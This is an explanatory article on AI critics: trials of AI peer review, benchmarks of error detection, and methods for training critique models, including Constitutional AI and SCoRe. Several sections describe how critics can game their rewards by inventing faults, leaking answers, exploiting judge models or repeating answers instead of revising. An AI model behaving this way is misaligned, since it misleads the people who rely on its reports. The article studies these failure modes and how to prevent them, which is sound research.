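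In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and the survey was voluntary, so people's attitudes toward AI could have influenced both their ratings and their decision to respond.

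Among the reviewers and organisers who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These answers support adding an AI review to human reviews, as AAAI did, more than replacing a human review with one.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. GPT-5.2 more often raised significant, well-supported points, but also made more factual mistakes.

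An earlier study by Liang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often GPT-4's feedback agreed with human reviewers'. For *Nature* journals, the points GPT-4 raised overlapped with a human reviewer's by about 31%, slightly more than the 29% overlap between two human reviewers. This shows that GPT-4 raised the kinds of points that reviewers raise, but not that the points were correct. Because human reviewers overlap so little with each other, a critic could also differ from one reviewer on most points and still be useful.

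### Feedback for authors

A critic can do more for a paper before publication, while the authors can still change it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, using 31,020 preprints posted online in early 2024. For about half of the preprints, the authors received an email with a link to AI feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check, while the other authors received nothing.

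Within a month, the papers whose authors got the email had 12.55% more revisions than the others. This was 0.005 extra revisions per paper, or one for every 200 papers, because few authors in either group posted a new version so soon. The estimate includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. But no group received an email without feedback, so being reminded of the paper might have prompted some of the extra revisions.

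The increase was statistically significant among authors from regions where English is not dominant (19.9%) and among authors early in their careers (18.9%), but not among authors from English-speaking regions or those with longer careers. Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback is most useful to people who have few colleagues to ask. The study counted revisions and did not have experts judge whether the papers improved.

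Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) offers more thorough checking. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe how it works:

1. One agent divides the paper into sections that may overlap, and allocates more computation to the difficult ones.
2. Other agents check one section each, with the whole paper available for reference.
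3. A final agent removes duplicates, searches the web for signs of invented theorems or references, and writes the report.

Authors could use PAT shortly before the submission deadlines of two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. One author reported a simple bug that the team had overlooked for months, and said that fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages. In the ICML survey, 31% of respondents said the feedback led them to run new experiments. Such changes to the work are better evidence than general satisfaction, but the authors reported them themselves, and nobody compared their papers with those of similar authors who had not used the tool.

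Surveys of this kind can be hard to interpret. Jayaram and colleagues report that 90.7% of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3%. The two accounts also give different numbers of respondents (733 and 869). Both give 35.4% as the share for whom PAT found theory gaps that took more than an hour to fix, but according to the retrospective, this share includes only authors whose papers contained theory.

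Satisfaction was also much higher than accuracy. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, yet over 90% at both conferences would use PAT again. Authors know their own papers well and can quickly discard a mistaken objection. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report that STOC authors did this in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. A less experienced author might find it harder.

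### How many errors do the tools find?

Several teams have measured how well models find known errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that had led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors (recall), but only 6.1% of the faults it reported, about one in 16, matched a known error (precision).

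In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a checker in which GPT-5 lists possible mistakes and a second GPT-5 call removes false alarms. They planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. They also examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

Newer models explain only part of the jump from 6.1% to 83.2%. Son and colleagues counted every report that didn't match an acknowledged error as false, whereas Bianchi and colleagues accepted any genuine mistake, including a wrong cross-reference. Bianchi's team considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious, which is about 27% of everything the checker reported. That figure may be high for an ordinary paper, because the team chose papers in which the checker had reported at least one serious mistake.

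Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 29 errors in equations and proofs from Son and colleagues' collection. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%, or 26 of the 29. The researchers compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all 91 errors in the collection, many of them duplicated images. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% within four attempts. Some of the retractions may also have been in Gemini's training data. PAT's recall is therefore most fairly compared with the single call's.

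| Study | Errors used to measure recall | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues (o3) | 91 real errors | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted errors | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted errors | 63.9% | Not reported |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | 89.7% | Not reported |

Without knowing a tool's precision, we can't tell how much work it creates for its users. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. An author would have to check about 100 issues to find it. They designed PAT to avoid this problem, but their test doesn't show how well it succeeds.

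False alarms are most common in mathematics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers papers with no planted errors and had a panel judge the faults they reported. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. But among the most advanced systems, 30% of the mathematical faults reported in astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Mathematical errors were also the kind that the checker in Bianchi and colleagues' test found most reliably, so a critic can be relatively good at finding these errors and still raise many false alarms about them.

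Research mathematics seems especially difficult for models to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested model verifiers on papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight attempts, the verifiers had missed about 40% of the known errors. They also reported several other faults per paper, some of which may have been real errors that the authors hadn't mentioned.

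Model reviewers can also fail to notice missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Combining systems clearly improved recall, but it would also add false alarms, which the study did not measure. A tool such as *PaperDoctor* (2026), which reruns some of a paper's experiments, could in principle find faults that are not visible in the text.

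### Better drafts or better writers?

Feedback can improve a piece of writing without teaching its writer anything. In the ICLR trial, one reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on too few visual tasks. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection or segmentation, and what challenges would arise. The reviewer pasted both questions into the review word for word, which made the review more useful to the paper's authors but may have taught the reviewer little about writing the next one.

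To measure learning, researchers have to look at later work the writer does without help. Suppose a teacher randomly gives half a class AI feedback on an essay, and blind graders give the revised essays an average of 72 marks, compared with 66 for the rest. A month later everyone writes an essay by hand, and both groups average 66. The feedback improved the first essay but didn't make the students better at writing without it. If the feedback group had instead averaged 63 on the second essay, that would be evidence for Tao's worry that reliance on AI weakens people's skills.

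The trials with researchers and reviewers, who are professional writers, did not test skill in this way. Thakkar and colleagues compared reviews, not the same people's later unaided work. Wang and colleagues followed authors for a year, but they measured use of AI. Among authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI text, a detection program estimated the AI-written share of later abstracts at 15.0% for those who had received feedback and 14.2% for the others. The difference is small, and detection programs make errors, but it suggests that receiving AI feedback once made people slightly more likely to let AI write for them.

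The evidence that model feedback helps students is mainly expert opinion. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report that 75% of the STOC authors surveyed thought PAT had educational value for students. Those authors could already tell good feedback from bad, but a student who can't may believe the model when it reports an error that isn't there.

Feedback from one system could also make different people's writing more alike. In the ICLR trial, the system generated nearly 70,000 comments, and almost half were requests for the reviewer to clarify a concern about methods. Many of the published examples begin with nearly the same phrase about making a comment more constructive or actionable. If thousands of reviewers follow such advice or copy the suggested wording, their reviews may become more similar even as each one improves. Raters who see one pair of versions at a time can't detect this, so a study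 would have to compare how similar the reviews are within each group.

Uniformity may do little harm in peer reviews, where clarity matters more than an individual voice. It would do more harm in essays or fiction. It could also affect papers, since some respondents to AAAI's survey worried that authors would write to please AI reviewers even if scientific quality suffered.

### Who decides that the text is better?

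When a model judges a revision, a higher score may reflect only the model's preferences, not an improvement for readers. Suppose a model favors introductions that list the paper's contributions and advises an author to add such a list. After the author adds it, the same model raises its score from 6 to 8, but human readers who don't know which version is the revision give both a 6. This bias can arise even if the author writes every word, so it is separate from a model's preference for its own text. A judge model from another company may have the same bias.

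It therefore matters who judged each result.

| Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers with help found more planted flaws (Saunders and colleagues) | The people who planted the flaws |
| Revised reviews were better (Thakkar and colleagues) | Two researchers who didn't know which version was which |
| Reviewers used 12,222 of the system's comments (Thakkar and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote the comments |
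| AI reviews beat human ones on six of nine criteria (Biswas and colleagues) | Authors, reviewers and organisers who knew which reviews were by AI |
| AAAI's system found 63.9% of planted errors (Biswas and colleagues) | A model |
| 83.2% of reported mistakes were real (Bianchi and colleagues) | The researchers who built the checker |
| PAT found 89.7% of known errors (Jayaram and colleagues) | A model, with each decision checked by one of the researchers |
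| Authors revised more papers after feedback (Wang and colleagues) | Public records of each paper's versions |

A model judge is less of a problem when its task is narrow. Taste matters little in deciding whether a review mentions a particular planted error, but a great deal in deciding whether one version of a paper is better than another. A person can also check whether the review mentions the error, as happened with PAT.

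None of the results in the table comes from blinded readers comparing a paper before and after AI feedback. Wang and colleagues used a program to classify the authors' edits and found a slight tendency towards more changes of substance, but such changes can make a paper worse. Because the original and revised versions are both public, experts could compare them without knowing which came first. They would need to do the same for the control group, since authors who revise without AI feedback presumably improve their papers too.

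## How are models trained to write better critiques?

Most critics that review papers are general-purpose models with detailed instructions. Developers can also train a model to criticise, usually with reinforcement learning, and must then decide which critiques to reward. Suppose a solution to a maths problem goes wrong in step 3 and ends with 40 instead of 36. A good critique would point to step 3, but the model can also earn each of the usual rewards in an easier way.

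| What earns the reward | A poor critique that could earn it |
|---|---|
| A rater likes the critique | A confident, polite request for more detail |
| The generator's revision is right | "The answer is 36" |
| The verdict on the solution is right | "Wrong, because step 5 divides by zero", when it doesn't |

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring critiques more likely whatever the reason for the score, so a critic can learn any of these shortcuts.

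### Agreement with people

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings, and planted bugs so the contractors knew what a good critique should mention. Without that knowledge, a rater may prefer a critique because it sounds right. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-sounding critiques lead to better writing. They kept the draft and generator the same and replaced a small critic with larger ones. A judge model consistently rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but on average the revisions hardly improved.

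*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that reads two responses to a request, writes a critique comparing them and picks the better one. It rewards the model for agreeing with critiques that people wrote. Developers usually reward such a model only for picking the response that people preferred. A random guess is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with it.

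The training data are 60,000 pairs of responses with a known preference, of which only 12,000 also have a human critique. For these, another model turned the human critique into a list of key points that a good critique should cover. Li and colleagues used the lists to train a helper, which writes lists for the other 48,000 pairs and marks whether a new critique gets each point right, leaves it out or gets it wrong. The critique's score is

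2 × right / (2 × right + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. However good its critique, the model gets zero reward if it picks the wrong response, and 1 plus this score multiplied by a weight if it picks the right one.

The table gives average scores on seven tests of reward models, for two models that Li and colleagues trained in different ways.

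| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Reward for the right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Added reward for similarity to human critiques (RM-NLHF, an earlier method) | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The critiques also improved. When Li and colleagues removed the key-point score from Gemma's reward, the share of correct choices that came with an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26%. A model judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones. In a separate test, two other models revised answers to maths, programming and general requests, and the answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with those of the other methods.

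The reward still doesn't penalize false alarms, because the score counts only the points on the list. A critique that covers every point and adds three invented faults would score a perfect 1, while a real fault that the list omits adds nothing to the score. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods, so the model doesn't seem to beat them by listing every possible fault, but length doesn't show how many of the faults are real.

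### Rewarding the improvement

Developers can instead ignore how a critique reads and measure its effect on the work:

reward = expected quality of the revision − quality of the original

The quality is an expected value because a generator can write many different revisions from one critique. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If the original fails and 60% of the revisions pass, the critique scores 0.6. If the original passes and 60% of the revisions still do, it scores −0.4. Without subtracting the original's score, both critiques would score 0.6, although the first improves the program on average and the second makes it worse. *ReCrit* (2026) raises the same objection to rewarding a generator only for its final answers, since a repaired answer then gets the same reward as one that was right from the start.

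Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, train a code critic this way, but simplify the reward by not subtracting the original program's quality. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, the generator revises the program once with each, and each critique's reward depends on how its revision compares with the group's average. Subtracting the original's quality would change nothing, because it is the same for the whole group. If one of four revisions passes, the average is 0.25, so the successful critique is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. If all the revisions pass or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

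The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and Xie and colleagues trained only the critic. The training set had 18,820 competition programming problems with tests. Before reinforcement learning, they ran the generator's programs on the tests, gave the model the results and had it write critiques. They then trained it to produce the same critiques without the results. The table shows one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

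| Critic | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after imitating critiques | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The trained critic repaired no more programs than GPT-4o did, and scored higher only because it broke fewer correct ones. Training by imitation alone made the critic's verdicts more accurate, but its critiques broke so many correct programs that the final score was no better than an untrained critic's. The untrained critic also reached 11.8% when it could see the test results, so the training helped about as much as access to the tests.

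Over five rounds, the trained critic raised the score to 16.2%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o and 9.2% for the untrained model. These are fair comparisons between critics, but they don't show whether the generator would have done as well with fresh attempts and a way to choose among them.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) applies the same idea to agents, which work through a task in many steps. Its method, Caddie, pauses an agent at a random step and has the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then finishes the task once with each piece, and the critic is rewarded for each success. Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong, which would be difficult because an agent may need to take an unproductive step to learn something.

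On 200 questions that require facts from several passages, a small agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone, 23.3% with an untrained critic and 46.9% with the trained one. Training the agent itself on the task raised its success rate by a similar amount, to 49.7%, so the critic may have partly learned how to do the task as well as how to find faults. But a critic trained for the improved agent raised the rate further, to 63.6%, so critic training also added something the agent had not learned from its own training.

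### Critiques that give away the answer

The improvement reward doesn't depend on why the revision is right. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on short tasks, the best strategy for a critic may be to solve the problem itself and tell the generator to copy the solution. The critic then acts as a second generator. Its critique doesn't explain what was wrong with the first answer, and if its own solution is wrong, the generator copies the mistake. This is less of a risk on tasks with many steps and tool calls, because a single comment usually can't complete them.

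Xie and colleagues measured how similar each revised program was to the original. The average similarity was 0.48 when the untrained model criticised its own work and 0.31 with the trained critic. They take this as a sign that the trained critic is more willing to recommend major changes when a program needs them. The lower similarity could also mean that the critic had learned to propose its own solution, and this measurement can't distinguish the two explanations.

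It is easier to study how feedback leaks answers when the critic has the answer key. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) varied the model that gave feedback and had a separate model judge whether the feedback gave away information that made the problem trivial. On difficult maths and language puzzles, the feedback models leaked less when they had no reference answer or solution. Withholding the key therefore reduces leaks, but also makes it harder for the critic to find the fault.

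Other researchers let the critic see the answer, then filter its feedback. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) scans each piece of feedback and masks any text that reveals the answer. In one experiment, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) deletes a reported error if the feedback on it contains the reference answer and the student's solution does not. A filter that searches for the answer itself would catch "The answer is 36" but could miss "Your answer is too high by 4".

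### A correct verdict and real faults

Developers can reward a critic for a correct verdict when people or tests have already established whether the work is right. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests. The model gets +1 if its yes or no matches the test results and −1 otherwise, and its reasons aren't scored. That may be enough to filter out bad work, but a programmer who has to fix the code needs the reasons to be right too.

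Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how this kind of reward can produce invented faults. Their critic reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They began with 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The critic's reward was

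1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it leaves out a case. A critic that gives it 0 for an algebra mistake that isn't there still gets the full reward of 1.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to check the critique. Mathematicians rated the critic's analyses by whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the second verifier learned to predict those ratings. The researchers multiplied the critic's reward by the second verifier's rating. In the example, the critique with the invented mistake gets a rating of 0, so the critic's reward becomes 1 × 0 = 0.

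The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the second verifier gave those ratings, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the gain could come from critiques that the second verifier wrongly accepts, so new ratings from the mathematicians would be better evidence. The reward also doesn't require the critic to list every error. A critic that names only one of three fatal errors can still give the right score for a valid reason.

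The second verifier later helped replace the mathematicians. For each new proof, the critic wrote several analyses, and the second verifier voted on whether the reported faults were real. The proof got the lowest score given by any analysis if enough analyses with that score passed this check. If no analysis reported a genuine fault, the proof got a score of 1. This process supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. A flaw that every analysis missed would still enter the training data as part of a proof labelled correct, so training could reinforce the critic's tendency to miss such flaws.

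Outside the training loop, the final model, which both writes and checks proofs, attempted 24 problems from three competitions, and mathematicians marked its best proofs. For the problems it fully solved, the proofs had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. For the others, the model usually identified the genuine faults. These results suggest that the model is a good critic, but 24 problems are too few to estimate how often it accepts a bad proof.

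Training can also reward a critic both for finding faults and for helping to fix them. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trains models to build web pages, first rewards the critic for correctly identifying which requirements a page fails, then adds a reward for how much its critique helps the repair. This order should make it harder for the critic to learn to rely on lucky rewrites before it can tell what is wrong.

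### Critics that change with the generator

Creative writing has no test or answer key, and a generator can improve a draft without using the critique. Kim and colleagues therefore reward a critique only if the improvement seems to result from it. Their judge model receives the request, draft, critique and revision, and gives a single score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore. The score depends on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved and whether the result still fits the request.

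Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both the generator and the critic. They trained the critic on 6,000 requests for creative writing and, separately, on 6,000 research questions. To test the critiques, they had the untrained generator revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.3 out of 100 on WritingBench, a writing test scored by a model.

| Feedback | Gain in points |
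|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for how good its critiques look | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain would have occurred without any critique. The rest depended on the critique matching the text, since a critique of a different text helped less than no critique at all. The critic trained to write critiques that a judge would rate highly did worse than the other trained critics, but still better than the much larger untrained one.

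A critic trained with TAIScore could also learn to exploit the judge. To check, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 requests. It picked the same best revision as the original judge for 89.5% of the requests. This makes it less likely that the critic exploited a quirk of one judge, but two models can share a preference. The researchers also trained the generator on revisions from each critic, then had three people compare the resulting texts for 50 requests without knowing their source. The majority preferred the TAIScore version to the large untrained critic's version 35 times to 7, with 7 ties.

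As the generator improves, old advice can become redundant, and advice once too hard to follow can become useful. In each of the full method's three rounds, the critic trains on its effect on the current generator, and then the generator trains on revisions that a judge prefers to the original drafts. This raised the generator's own WritingBench score from 72.3 to 76.7, compared with 76.0 when each model trained only once on the same total number of examples. People preferred the three-round version's texts 36 times to 5, with 8 ties. The critic's adaptation may not explain all of these results, because the rounds also let the generator learn from revisions of its own more recent drafts.

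A critic that adapts closely to one generator may help others less. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each with a different generator, then used each critic to produce training revisions for Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the critic trained with the smaller Qwen3-4B and 2.3 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. The mismatched critics therefore provided roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the benefit.

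Critics trained on results alone also help some models and tasks more than others. The Caddie critic was trained with a four-billion-parameter agent, but it raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a far stronger model, from 38.6% to 51.0% when the questions came with their source passages. When the agents had to search Wikipedia, it raised the success rates of three models it had not been trained with by 0.8 to 6.2 percentage points. On a harder web-search test, one version of the critic lowered another model's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

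The code critic by Xie and colleagues had a similar problem. With GPT-4o as the generator, it raised the CodeContests score from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, which has more recent problems, the generator scored 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained version of the critic. Anyone who changes the generator should therefore test the critic again.

### Learning from a stronger model's critiques

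*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to imitate GPT-5, without using rewards. One model reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric for that answer, with a 0-to-5 scale for each criterion. A second model takes one criterion at a time and produces a score, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. For example, if an answer keeps a negative value for a length, the reason would identify the missing check, and the suggestion would be to add a step that rules out negative values before the conclusion.

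GPT-5 wrote the example rubrics and responses for questions from five collections of reasoning problems. The researchers kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answer the same score as GPT-5. This left about 43,000 rubrics and 1.18 million critiqued answers for training. Human raters scored the tailored rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.33 for a fixed nine-point checklist.

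Training raised the correlation between a Qwen3.5 model's scores and the reference scores from 0.83 to 0.96. The gain in revisions was smaller. A trained Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse, compared with 69.5% and 10.8% before training. An untrained model twice the size improved 73.8%. Writing out the critique seemed to help, because a version trained to produce only the rewritten answer improved 62.4%, compared with 73.5% for the full version of the same model.

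A critic trained by imitation has no reward to exploit, but it can inherit its teacher's blind spots, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Their teacher, GPT-5, also judged whether each rewritten answer was better, so the results show improvement by the teacher's own standards. It judged each rewrite only on the criterion that prompted the change. If that criterion was completeness, a rewrite that added a missing step would still count as an improvement even if it made the argument harder to follow.

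## Can criticism improve the model itself?

A revision repairs one answer. If developers also train the generator on the revision, it may avoid the same mistake next time without a critic. A good critique can then improve thousands of later answers, but a false alarm that gets into the training data can make as many worse.

### Constitutional AI

The method that made this idea widely known comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a model that avoids harmful answers without having people label which answers are harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests, and wrote 16 principles for it to apply. These principles are the "constitution". The first stage of training works as follows:

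1. The model answers a request designed to draw out a harmful reply.
2. The researchers give it a randomly chosen principle and ask it to criticise its answer. One version asks for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove such content.
4. It repeats the criticism and revision three more times, with a new random principle each time.
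5. The researchers fine-tune another model on the requests and the revised answers.

The training data leave out the critiques, so the new model learns to give answers like the revised ones straight away. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 requests. People wrote 42,496 of them for earlier work that included *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and a model generated the rest. The researchers also trained the new model on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

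The next stage replaces human raters of harmlessness with a model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a request, and a feedback model uses a principle to pick the less harmful one. People still provide all the helpfulness labels. Those labels and the feedback model's choices train a reward model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In its basic form, this stage produces preferences but no written critiques.

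Bai and colleagues hired raters to talk to the models and compare their answers. After the first stage, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only one but more harmful than a model trained on human labels of harm. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than both. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told raters to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones. The human labels used to train the older model had probably rewarded evasion, and the researchers suspect this lowered its scores.

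### Did the critiques matter?

The researchers also had models revise their answers without criticising them first. They scored both kinds of revision with a reward model trained on human judgements of harm. For small models, writing a critique first led to less harmful revisions. For large models, it made almost no difference, much as Saunders and colleagues had found with summaries.

The researchers found many of the largest model's critiques inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were still usually less harmful. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model gives tips. After the first critique, the revised answer calls theft unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The third critique is wrong that the answer fails to mention that theft is illegal. The objection in the fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for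 young children, who don't come up anywhere in the conversation, and the last revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal.

The critiques may have mattered so little because the revision request already includes an instruction to remove harmful content, which a large model can follow without first listing what is wrong. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help it find subtler harms. Their comparison scored only the revisions, so it doesn't show whether training on revisions written after a critique produces a better model than training on revisions written without one.

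Scores for harmlessness rose with each of the four rounds of revision, but scores for helpfulness fell. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the method succeeds only when the revision scores higher than the original. These revisions meet that condition for harmlessness but not for helpfulness.

### What developers do now

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but the document has changed a great deal. The version published in January 2026 is over 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic used an earlier version in training Claude Opus 4.5. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move from a simple list of principles towards teaching the model how to think.

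Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude itself uses it to create training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that the constitution is used to rank responses during training. Ranking resembles the reinforcement learning stage of the 2022 method and doesn't require a written critique.

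Other developers have adopted the approach with different principles. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). One attraction is that people can read, cite and dispute a written principle, as *Living constitutions* (2026) points out. This is hard to do with tens of thousands of separate ratings.

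### Training a model to correct itself

Constitutional AI trains a model to give better first answers. Developers can also train a model to revise its answers well, which prompting alone rarely achieves on reasoning problems. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested this kind of training on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 500 competition maths problems. The model answered each problem, then reviewed its answer without being told whether it was right. Before any training for revision, the review lowered its accuracy by 11.2 percentage points.

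The obvious remedy is to show the model examples of good corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried this with the model's own successful corrections, and with wrong answers paired with separate right answers to the same problem. They also tested versions with added examples in which a right answer stays right. The table compares these approaches with their method, SCoRe. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

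| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
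| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections has no examples of leaving a right answer alone, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples of unchanged right answers reduced this damage, but the model trained on pairs then corrected no wrong answers.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the examples contain mistakes that the original model made, but training changes the model, so it later makes different mistakes. In one test, the model trained on pairs got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, a model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh answers removes the mismatch but still allows this shortcut. When the researchers tried ordinary reinforcement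 learning, the model soon stopped changing its answers.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages to make the shortcut less attractive. During the first stage, the model earns a reward only for a correct second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't do well by perfecting its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it. During the second stage, the model earns a reward for each correct answer plus a bonus for progress:

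bonus = α × (second answer's reward − first answer's reward)

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The researchers choose the number α, ideally above 1. With α = 2, for example, the totals are as follows.

| First answer | Second answer | Rewards for the two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
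| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 | −2 | −1 |

The bonus strongly discourages the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also gives a higher reward for fixing a wrong first answer than for being right both times. First-answer accuracy in the maths results was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model exploited this incentive.

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between the original model, which lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, and SCoRe, which gained 4.4. But a user of the original model could have skipped the revision and kept 52.6%. SCoRe's revised answers scored 11.8 points higher than that, and 7.4 of those points came from better first answers. A fairer comparison is with a model that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning to answer only once. It scored 61.8%, which is 2.6 points below SCoRe's revised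 answers, or 13 problems out of 500.

Even so, the model learned something about when to revise. The original model fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at rates that would have made revision worthwhile only if its accuracy had been below 24%. SCoRe raised that break-even point to 86%. The single-answer model lost 2.4 points when it revised, so training a model to be right the first time doesn't automatically teach it to review its work.

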